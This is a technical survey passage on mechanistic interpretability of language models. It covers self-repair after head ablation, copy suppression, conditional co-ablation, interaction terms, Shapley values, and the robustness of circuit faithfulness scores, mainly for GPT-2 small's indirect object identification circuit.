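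Rushing and Nanda traced anti-erasure to individual neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. In Pythia-160M, the strongest repairers usually lowered the correct token's logit before a head was removed and lowered it less afterward.

The neurons that compensate for a removed head vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. The strongest repairers also explain only part of the layer's change, because many other neurons change slightly in both directions and those changes partly cancel.

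### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also erase. A copy suppression head attends to a word that earlier components predict and lowers that word's logit. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, are copy suppression heads that attend to "Mary" because the name movers have written "Mary" into the residual stream.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) tested this by changing only what the negative heads receive from the name movers, replacing it with the name movers' output on a prompt with three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John", with an average difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Without the name movers' signal, these heads no longer single out the right answer, so ablating the name movers also removes most of the suppression that counteracts them.

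Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same dependence in the logit difference. The noising effect of head 10.7 is −1.25 in the otherwise normal model but +0.27 once they ablate the name movers, so the head then helps slightly.

This may account for much of the repair in IOI. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, they recorded how much every other head directly contributed to the logit difference.

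| Heads | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backup heads gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads gained 1.17. Those 133 include the negative name movers, which are the obvious candidates for much of the gain, though these totals don't separate them from the rest. The usual explanation, that backup heads take over from the removed ones, covers only about half of the compensation.

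It is less clear how far this extends to other models. In a version of GPT-2 small trained separately at Stanford, *Copy Suppression* found a head that opposed the right answer less after earlier name movers were removed. But that head attended equally to "Mary" and the second "John" in the normal run, so it isn't the same kind of copy suppression head.

### Conditional co-ablation

If a backup becomes important only when other heads fail, one can look for it by making them fail. The analyst chooses a primary set of heads, such as the three name movers. Conditional co-ablation then measures the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once from the normal model and once after removing the primary set:

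growth = size of the effect with the primary set removed − size of the effect in the normal model

Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in all the logits, weighted by the model's original probabilities. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero. The measure is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish helping from hurting. Without subtracting a head's effect in the normal model, a head that is always important would look like a backup.

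They also prove that ordinary scores can fail to tell a backup from an irrelevant head. Let q be 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and let b be the backup's activation, normally 1. Suppose the logits are

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is the change that produces the right answer. While q is 1, the factor in front of b is zero. Removing the backup does nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is zero as well. An irrelevant head with the same activation gives exactly the same readings, so no score that uses only a head's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect can separate them. Once q is 0, removing the backup loses all of w, while removing the irrelevant head still does nothing.

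The proof shows only that such a pair can exist in some model. Real backups may not be perfectly dormant, so Gong and colleagues tested several rankings on GPT-2 small. They removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, and ranked all 141 heads outside the primary set. The table gives the probability that a random documented backup ranks above a random one of the other heads, where 0.5 is chance.

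| Ranking | Requires removing the name movers? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ablation | No | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | No | 0.650 |
| AtP\* | No | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after removal, without the subtraction | Yes | 0.758 |
| Growth | Yes | 0.941 |
| Growth in the AtP\* estimate | Yes | 0.938 |
| Growth in the direct contribution to the logit difference | Yes | 0.971 |
| Activity that rises and falls with the name movers' | No | 0.93 |
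| Attention to the right name | No | 0.96 |

Comparing the two conditions matters more than how one measures the effect. AtP\* does nearly as well as real ablation when it also uses both conditions.

But the last two rows show that one can find these backups without removing anything. Neither ranking contradicts the proof, because one compares a head with the name movers instead of scoring it alone, and the other uses the fact that name movers attend to the right name. If an analyst already knows what the primary heads do, looking for other heads that do the same may be enough. Conditional co-ablation is more useful when nobody knows what a backup would look like.

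A score of 0.941 is also less decisive than it sounds, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are documented backups, and only four of those are among the eight heads with the largest growth. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them raises the score to 0.984 and puts all eight backups in the top 20, but the ratio is unstable for heads that have almost no effect in the normal model.

Two controls support the method. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that resembled the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers lowered the score to about 0.40, so general damage doesn't reveal the backups. They also repeated the main experiment with LayerNorm's divisors fixed at their normal values. The score rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling isn't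 the main cause of their response.

The usual scores understate the importance of heads that can compensate for each other, as removing them in groups shows. Removing the name movers together lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30, but removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30. MLPs can also compensate for each other. In the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the second MLP in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.37 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11.

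### Stopping the backups from responding

A head that becomes more active after an ablation may not contribute to the recovery. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held other heads at their normal outputs so they could not respond. If a head's response had been helping, holding that head fixed should lower the logit difference further.

| Heads held at their normal outputs | Further loss | Documented backups among them |
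|---|---|---|
| The documented backups | 0.57 | 8 of 8 |
| Top eight by growth | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by shared activity with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by AtP\* on the normal model | 1.36 | 0 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The documented backups' response accounts for only 0.57 of the total repair of 2.24, or about a quarter. The eight heads chosen by AtP\* produced a larger loss, and none of them is a documented backup.

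Copy suppression may explain this. A negative name mover frozen at its normal output keeps pushing "Mary" down even though the name movers no longer push "Mary" up. The freezing test would count it as a head that contributes to repair, although when unfrozen it only stops opposing the answer. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, was repeatedly among the eight heads whose direct contribution grew most, and freezing those eight caused a loss of 1.62. A large loss in this test therefore shows that a head's response matters, but not that the head is a backup.

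Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and also test whether the chosen heads play the same role as the documented backups. They removed the name movers together with each set of eight heads and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The heads with the most growth did not closely match the backups on logit difference, which was off by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. On the full set of predictions, they matched much better than random heads did, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47.

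### Other models, and who chooses the primary set

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is the only case with documented backups, so tests elsewhere have to be indirect. Gong and colleagues studied eight models from six families, including Pythia, Gemma and Llama, and treated the four strongest induction heads in each model as the primary set. They then removed ten more heads and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens.

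In all eight models, removing the ten heads chosen by growth did more damage than removing ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.70. The average factor was 6.86 for heads chosen by AtP\*, applied to the normal model, and 6.59 for heads chosen by plain attribution patching. One Qwen model, where the factor was about 22, raises all three averages considerably. Growth therefore loses the clear advantage over gradient scores that it had on IOI. The test also can't show that growth found backups, because it includes damage from removing heads that were important all along.

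In a more direct test, Gong and colleagues compared each head's growth with the loss from freezing that head alone, using four primary sets and three types of prompt for each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. Growth is therefore only a weak indication of which heads repair the damage.

The method also needs an analyst to supply the primary set. On IOI it still works if the analyst knows only some of the three name movers, scoring 0.94 with one and 0.97 with two. Adding unrelated heads to the three name movers lowers the score more, to 0.92 with one unrelated head and 0.74 with four.

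This is a serious limitation, because self-repair makes the primary heads hard to find. Removing the name movers one at a time produces a total drop of only 0.30, so an analyst who relied on individual ablations might never identify them and would have no primary heads to condition on. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem for heads that write the answer themselves, but not for heads that act through other components.

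### Do the IOI backups really replace the name movers?

After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues classified as backups the eight heads outside the other groups that most affected the logit difference. They described their 2% cut-off as arbitrary and found that only four of the eight behave much like name movers. These four should be the clearest backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by measuring each head's noising effect with and without the name movers.

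| Head | Behaviour according to Wang and colleagues | Effect in the normal model | Change after ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | +0.05 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | +0.05 | +0.07 |
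| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit | +0.34 | +0.03 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and raises its logit | −0.36 | +0.60 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers barely change. The eight changes add up to about 1.06, and more than half of that comes from head 11.2, which hurts performance on the task in the normal model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that backup name movers compensate for the removal.

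This result conflicts less with Gong and colleagues' results than it first seems to. They also measured each documented backup's effect on the logit difference, and found that the average rose from 0.046 to 0.102 after they removed the name movers. The average rise in the table above is 0.13. In both studies, the eight heads matter more as a group after the removal, but a group average can't show that some of them don't respond.

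The choice of metric probably explains much of what remains. Growth counts changes in all the logits, but for each of the eight backups, less than 1% of this effect lies in the direction that separates the two names. A head can therefore have high growth while its effect on the logit difference stays the same.

Wang and colleagues did look at the logit difference, but they measured direct effects, while the noising effect also includes the response of later heads. If head 10.10 writes "Mary" more strongly once the name movers are gone, the negative name mover 11.10 might also suppress "Mary" more strongly, so that removing 10.10 would lower the logit difference no more than before. Copy suppression would then mask the backup's growth, just as it masks the name movers' importance. Neither study tests this directly, and it can't be the full explanation, because head 10.2 is followed by the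 same heads and its effect grew by 0.26.

The replacements also differ. Gong and colleagues used zeros, which promote no name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used each head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names, so the replaced name movers still promoted some name. If the backups respond when no name has appeared in the residual stream, zeros would activate them, but the other replacement might not.

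Gong and colleagues repeated their test with resampled outputs and got a score of 0.961. But they drew each replacement from a random position in a random IOI prompt, where a name mover usually isn't promoting the next name, so this doesn't settle whether the choice of replacement is decisive. Wang and colleagues' original experiment is better evidence that it isn't. They used averages over prompts with three unrelated names, which preserve the information that a name comes next, and still found the backups.

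The metric probably matters more than the replacement. Measuring the direct and total effects of each of the eight heads under both replacements would test this. Until then, "backup name mover" describes how a group of heads contributes to the logits after an ablation. It isn't safe to assume that each head in the group makes the model less dependent on the name movers.

### A learned function or a by-product?

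Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes self-repair, because training with dropout favors models that have backup components. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout, and the model still shows self-repair, so dropout can't be the general explanation. It might strengthen the effect in models that are trained with it.

McGrath and colleagues find self-repair puzzling because nobody ablates a model in ordinary use, so protecting against it seems to waste parameters. They suggest that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would make robustness temporarily useful. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

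Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models learn to repair themselves, but changed their minds when they found the LayerNorm effect, which is clearly a by-product of dividing by a smaller number. Anti-erasure and copy suppression don't require a repair function either, only a component that suppresses whatever the model already predicts, which could be useful for other reasons. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

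Rushing and Nanda propose explaining the remaining heads, which add more of the right answer after an ablation, with what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer acts to improve the estimate of the answer in the residual stream. Several heads can move a name, but once the earliest one has added it to the stream, the later ones don't add it again. If a researcher removes the early head, the name is still missing when a later head reads the stream, so the later head adds it.

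Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text when no head has been removed, so their function isn't limited to replacing removed heads. When the backups were given the residual stream that the name movers read, they began to copy names on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts too. Some heads also write less when their own output is already in the stream they read, as one would expect if heads stop writing once that output is present. One head in GPT-2 medium writes less in proportion to how much of its output the researchers add.

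The graded response in IOI fits this account. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the length of the backups' output vectors rose almost evenly, by about 4% of the original length per step, with no threshold at which the backups switched on. The backups seem to respond continuously to what is in the residual stream, and nothing suggests that they detect a failure.

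The hypothesis doesn't explain every case. Rushing and Nanda note that other components don't seem to make up for removed induction heads and previous-token heads, though they describe this as anecdotal. In Gong and colleagues' test, the correlation between growth and repair was nearly as high for induction heads (0.19) as for name movers (0.20), so induction heads may have some backup after all. The hypothesis also fits S-inhibition heads poorly, because they send a specific signal to later heads rather than improving a draft of the answer.

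On balance, the evidence suggests that self-repair is a by-product. The backup heads' ability to move names is learned, but there is no good evidence that training produced it to compensate for missing heads. A head that was inactive on all ordinary text and became active only after an ablation would be such evidence, but the best-known candidates also have functions on ordinary text.

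## Sets of components and the scoring of circuits

In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their documented backups together lowers performance on IOI by 0.72 more than the sum of the losses from removing each group separately. Neither group's score includes this extra loss, because it occurs only when both groups are missing. Anyone who ranks components one at a time and then treats the top-ranked ones as a set assumes that such losses are small.

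### The effect of removing a set

Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the effect of any joint ablation as an exact sum. Let cost(S) be the fall in the metric when a researcher ablates every component in the set S during a clean run. For two components,

cost(A, B) = cost(A) + cost(B) + cross(A, B)

The last term is the cross-component interaction, or cross term. It is the amount by which the damage from removing A changes once B has been removed, and vice versa. For the name movers and their backups, it is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

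With three components, there is a cross term for each of the three pairs and one for the triple:

cross(A, B, C) = cost(A, B, C) − cost(A, B) − cost(A, C) − cost(B, C) + cost(A) + cost(B) + cost(C)

The three-way interaction term is the part of three components' joint effect that the single and pairwise terms don't account for. Interaction terms for larger sets are calculated the same way, by summing the effects of all subsets with signs that alternate by subset size.

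The full expansion has one term for every non-empty set of components. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, it has 144 single terms, 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ terms in total. A ranking by single effects uses only the 144 single terms. Measuring every pair is possible in GPT-2 small, but the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, each of which needs its own run on every prompt.

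### Reading the sign

The cross term is easy to confuse with the interaction that separates noising from denoising, but in the simplest cases they have opposite signs. If either A or B is enough for the behaviour, removing one has no effect and removing both has an effect of 1, so the cross term is +1, while the interaction is −1. If the behaviour needs both, removing either or both has an effect of 1, so the cross term is −1, while the interaction is +1.

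The interaction and the cross term differ in sign because the interaction measures how much more a component helps when the rest of the model is working, while the cross term measures how much more its removal hurts when another component is missing. In a larger model the two need not mirror each other, since the interaction involves everything that bypasses the component and the cross term involves only one other specified component.

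Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured pairs of early MLPs in GPT-2 small under mean ablation on the greater-than task, and some cross terms were positive and others negative. Hanna and colleagues had described these MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that the third does not rely on the second. In a pure chain every cross term would be negative, because removing an early MLP also removes part of the input that later ones use.

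| Pair of MLPs | Cross term (logit difference) |
|---|---|
| First and second | −0.29 |
| First and third | −0.39 |
| First and fourth | −0.36 |
| Second and third | +0.22 |
| Second and fourth | −0.04 |
| Third and fourth | +0.13 |

The third MLP has a positive term with each of its neighbours, so it partly compensates for them. The chain description leaves out this compensation. Ablating with outputs from the corrupted prompt gave the same pattern.

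A positive cross term doesn't always mean redundancy. In the IOI circuit, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross terms, as expected when one head feeds another. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive cross terms, from +0.11 to +0.63, but the negative name movers hurt performance to begin with. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 raises the performance loss from removing head 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62, which only means that 10.7 does half as much harm as before. Interpreting a cross term therefore also requires the performance loss from removing each head alone.

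### Removing the circuit costs more than removing every head

Cross terms between large groups of components can be bigger than the groups' own effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated three sets of heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts. They replaced each head's output at every position with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
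| The 26 in the IOI circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Ablating all the heads does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, and this held on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also ablated, so without the circuit they must be pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross term between the two groups is −2.52.

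Patching all 144 heads exactly reproduces the corrupted run at the final position, because only attention can carry the names there. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the model should have no consistent preference between them. Ablating the circuit alone takes the model about 1.1 below this neutral point, where it prefers "John". This may be because "John" appears twice in the original prompt and heads outside the circuit favour repeated names when nothing suppresses them.

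The damage score for a set of components can therefore exceed the damage from removing all the heads, and the measured share of the behaviour in a set can fall outside the range of 0 to 100%.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic effects

For a small enough group, one can skip the expansion and try every combination. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, did this with ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Each head was either on or replaced by its average output, which gives 1,024 combinations. For each head they computed how much switching it on raises the logit difference in each of the 512 possible states of the other nine, and kept three numbers:

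- the gain in the least favourable state, which they call the head's unique contribution
- the gain when the other nine heads are all off
- the gain in the most favourable state

Redundancy is the second number minus the first, and synergy is the third minus the second. The table shows the gains themselves, which are easier to read.

| Head | Role | Least favourable | Other nine off | Most favourable |
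|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.27 | −0.05 | +0.53 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.21 | +0.15 | +0.19 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | +0.78 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | +0.32 | +0.47 | +1.82 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.22 | +0.37 | +1.51 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.44 |

Aghilar and colleagues call heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 "nearly invisible to first-order patching", referring to the middle column. That description fits 9.9 and 4.11, but head 10.0 is visible and has the wrong sign. Its score of −0.24 is as large in magnitude as that of one of the S-inhibition heads.

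The claim also depends on which single-component score is used. By the paper's definitions, the middle column measures the effect of restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated, so it resembles denoising. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' noising results, all three heads are among the 12 most helpful. These heads are therefore hard to detect when their partners are ablated, but not in every single-component test.

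The results for pairs mostly fit the known circuit. Induction and S-inhibition heads are strongly synergistic (0.38, with almost no redundancy), because the S-inhibition heads use the output of the induction heads. The duplicate-token head and the induction head are purely redundant (0.23), as expected of two routes to the same signal. Name movers are an exception, because the paper describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant with each other, but its averages for pairs of name movers are higher for synergy (0.27) than for redundancy (0.17).

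All of these scores are extremes, so one unusual state of the other heads can determine a head's least favourable gain, and the model may never be in that state on a real prompt. The enumeration also doesn't scale, since the full circuit of 26 heads has 67 million combinations.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed to divide a team's earnings among its members, give each component a single score that takes combinations into account. A component's Shapley value is how much the metric falls when that component is removed, averaged over all possible orders of removing the components one by one.

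*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) lists the properties that uniquely determine the Shapley value. The components' values add up to the total effect, two components that always contribute equally get equal values, a component that never matters gets zero, and a component's value for the sum of two metrics is the sum of its values for each metric. The first property is the main attraction of the Shapley approach, and ranking by single ablations lacks it.

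In terms of the expansion, every cross term is divided equally among the components in it. A component gets its own cost, half of each pairwise term it belongs to, a third of each triple, and so on. For the second and third MLPs on the greater-than task, taken as a team of two, this gives

- second MLP: 0.37 + 0.11 = 0.48
- third MLP: 0.52 + 0.11 = 0.63

These values add up to the joint effect of 1.11. Computing them exactly requires evaluating every combination of parts, so researchers either apply them to very few parts or truncate the expansion. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a head's importance among its query, key and value inputs, which have only eight combinations. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) keeps only the single and pairwise terms when it scores heads for pruning, although these terms are entropies of attention patterns rather than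 effects of ablation.

The equal division hides the relationship between components. Two components get ½ each whether either one is enough alone, both are necessary, or each adds half of the effect. The average of noising and denoising also fails to separate these cases, and for two components it is the same calculation.

The IOI knockout is a worse case. If the circuit is one player and the other 118 heads are the second, the second player's Shapley value is the average of its contribution with the circuit present (1.44) and with the circuit removed (−1.08), which is 0.18. These heads have large effects in both conditions, but the effects have opposite signs and mostly cancel in the average, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the heads hardly matter.

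Adding pairwise scores can fail too, as Aghilar and colleagues prove. Their example is a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. Knowing one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, so there is no pairwise effect, only a three-way one. One family of Shapley-style pair scores gives zero for each pair. Another spreads the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of plus or minus ¼, which look like ordinary pairwise interactions. Their own decomposition gives each input only a synergy of ½. The proof covers this function and others where all the interaction is among three or more parts, but it doesn't show how common such cases are in language models.

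### Why small circuits leave out backups

Researchers usually look for the smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour, which leaves out redundant parts. Chen and colleagues sort connections into either-or, both-needed and additive, and work out that this circuit contains every additive and both-needed connection but only one connection from each either-or group. A circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour must contain every either-or connection but needs only one from each both-needed group.

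The number of interchangeable connections a method finds depends on how it searches. A greedy search removes connections one at a time and restores those whose removal matters. When it reaches a pair of interchangeable connections, it discards the first, because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. The order of the search therefore determines which one it keeps. A gradient score evaluates both connections in the intact model and can miss both.

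Chen and colleagues checked their sorting of connections on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. Removing two both-needed connections changed the model's predictions about as much as removing one. Removing one either-or connection had little effect. Removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits by noising and denoising together. Removing these circuits from the model damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, so the new circuits contained more of the parts that matter. They also varied less between random seeds. With one search method, two 1,000-connection circuits for IOI differed in about 90 fewer connections on average than when the search used only noising. But the new circuits were no better at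 reproducing the model's behaviour by themselves, and Chen and colleagues say this makes it hard to show that they are better than existing circuits. One would expect this result if the usual test of a circuit can't detect missing backups.

### How researchers score a circuit

For IOI, the circuit faithfulness score is a ratio of two averages, the first taken with everything outside the circuit ablated:

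circuit faithfulness = average logit difference of the circuit ÷ average logit difference of the full model

A score of 100% means that, on average, the circuit favors the right name as strongly as the full model does. A higher score means that the circuit favors it more strongly, and a negative score means that the circuit favors the wrong name. The researcher usually ablates most of the model, so the score includes all the cross terms among the ablated components, and no ranking of single components predicts it.

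The knockout figures above show how much a circuit's score depends on the procedure. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit removed 1.44 of the 3.68 difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the circuit keeps 61% by that test. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the same 26 heads.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared seven published studies of circuits and found that no two used the same procedure. The biggest difference in their IOI results is between ablating heads and ablating connections. Ablating a head sends the replacement to every later component, while ablating a connection sends it to only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Their test therefore left every connection between two circuit heads in place, including those that their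 description excludes.

| Change to the original IOI test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Median well above 100% |
| Replace outputs with those from single prompts, not averages | Lower (not statistically significant when ablating connections) |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
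| Use only prompts where the right name comes second | Higher than where it comes first |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The result in the first row is the biggest problem for the published circuit. Ablating connections at the specified positions is the test that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, and the average score on it is close to 150%.

The last row involves only arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. The ratio of the averages is 3/3, or 100%, but the average of the ratios is (200% + 80%)/2 = 140%. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero, that prompt's ratio can dominate the average of the ratios.

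A circuit's score varies widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the scores spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reach tens of thousands of percent. The IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so some of its apparent success comes from overshoots on some prompts cancelling undershoots on others.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they replaced the outputs outside the circuit with outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy was 0%. Accuracy was much higher when they used average outputs instead. Even replacing every output in the model with averages gives about 33%, which is chance, because averages remove the information about the sport without favouring a wrong one. The original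 study was only meant to find where the model recalls the fact, so these results don't refute it.

### Does a task have one correct circuit?

Miller and colleagues argue that most of these choices have no single right answer, because the ablation helps define the task. On IOI, zero ablation suits the question of how GPT-2 decides both that a name should come next and which name it should be, while replacing activations with their averages over IOI-style prompts suits only the question of which name.

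Their clearest example is a compiled Tracr model whose program is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit under that test. It does count under zero ablation, because setting the value to zero destroys the position information.

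An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods reported that all three made mistakes. It judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods replaced outputs with those from other inputs. Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both the reference circuit and the methods, and had every method score connections. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both for this program and for one that reverses a list.

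A circuit score should be reported with the procedure used to compute it, since two studies using different procedures may report 87% and 61% for the same heads and both be right. However, the claim being tested determines some of the procedure. If it defines the circuit by connections or token positions, the circuit should be tested at that level.

### Scores over many circuit sizes

A further choice is where to cut off the ranking. Mueller and colleagues avoid it in their *MIB* benchmark by scoring circuits of several sizes. The two versions of the benchmark score summarise the curve of faithfulness f against size:

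- the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the curve
- the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the area between the curve and 1

Suppose a circuit for IOI includes the name movers but omits the negative name movers, and scores f = 1.3. This score raises its CPR but adds 0.3 to its CMD, where 0 is best. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), from a competition based on the benchmark, recommend CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including parts that work against the right answer.

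These scores cover circuits of many sizes, but the small circuits that researchers hope to understand have little effect on them. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* lists the ten sizes, which run from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, with seven of them at 10% or below. Because the area uses a linear scale, half of it comes from circuits with between 50% and 100% of the connections, and only a tenth from circuits with less than 10%. The benchmark also has to fix the ablation, the metric and the prompts, which makes methods comparable, but the score still depends on those choices.

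### Are circuits consistent and specific?

Even a circuit with a good score may not describe how the model does the task. It might fit the prompts on average but few of them individually, or it might consist of components that every task needs. Li and Subramani tested for both problems in their study of five models and six tasks, which found little difference between removing a task's own components and removing another task's.

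Each prompt's circuit is its top 10% of components, and the task's circuit contains those that appear for at least half of the prompts. They used two measures:

- reuse: the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit
- specificity gap: the drop in accuracy from zeroing the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from zeroing the other five tasks' circuits

Everything was repeated with individual MLP neurons in place of components. The table gives median reuse and the specificity gap in percentage points for two ways of scoring the parts.

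| | Heads and MLPs | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components are consistent but not specific, and circuits of neurons are the reverse. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. The consistency of component circuits also depends on the cut-off for including a component. Average reuse under EAP-IG falls to 38.5% if the task's circuit contains only components that appear for every prompt.

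For five of the six tasks, removing the components that were in that task's circuit but not in another task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, where removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit also served a task about the colours of objects, and took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. But Li and Subramani point out that tasks can share a component simply because every task needs it.

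Much of the lack of specificity probably comes from the MLPs. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits were 93.5% and 98.5% MLPs, and zeroing a whole MLP would harm performance on most tasks. The result is strong evidence against treating a list of top-scoring components as a mechanism specific to that task, but weaker evidence about circuits made only of attention heads, such as the hand-built one for IOI.

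### How much circuits vary between samples

The same method may also return a different circuit when the prompts change slightly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small vary across prompts. With exact patching, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half the mean. With gradient estimates of the same effects, it often exceeded the mean.

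An average can be reliable even when scores vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. Errors of that size can still change a circuit a lot if many connections have scores close to the cut-off for inclusion.

Méloux and colleagues then ran the whole search repeatedly on three tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the chat-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, varying the prompts in three ways. In the table, overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, and error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

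| How the prompts varied | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random resamples of the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling one dataset changes the circuit more than drawing a new dataset does. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. Part of the explanation may simply be that a resample draws prompts with replacement, so it repeats some and omits about 37% of them, which leaves fewer distinct prompts to average over.

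The settings of the search mattered even more. In the chat-tuned Llama model, they tried seven combinations of estimator, replacement and averaging rule and compared each circuit with the most typical one. On the greater-than task, six of the seven circuits had almost the same error (19% or 20%), but one of those six had an overlap of only 0.09 with the typical circuit, so nearly disjoint sets of connections passed the same test about equally well. On IOI the lowest overlap was 0.07. That comparison is less informative, because all seven circuits were tiny and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, and there is no reason to expect failed circuits to agree.

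Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers rerun the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. They describe the threshold as tentative, and none of the averages in the table clearly meets it. Their measure weights all connections equally, so the overlap could be low even if only a circuit's weakest connections change between runs. They tested only one family of gradient methods, and the exact measurements cover only GPT-2 small.

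### When single scores are enough

Single scores are enough to answer questions about removing one component, such as which head's removal most harms performance on these prompts, because cross terms don't affect the answer. Single scores are also a reasonable way to choose a set of components when their combined effect is close to the sum of their individual effects. This is most likely when the clean and corrupted prompts differ little.

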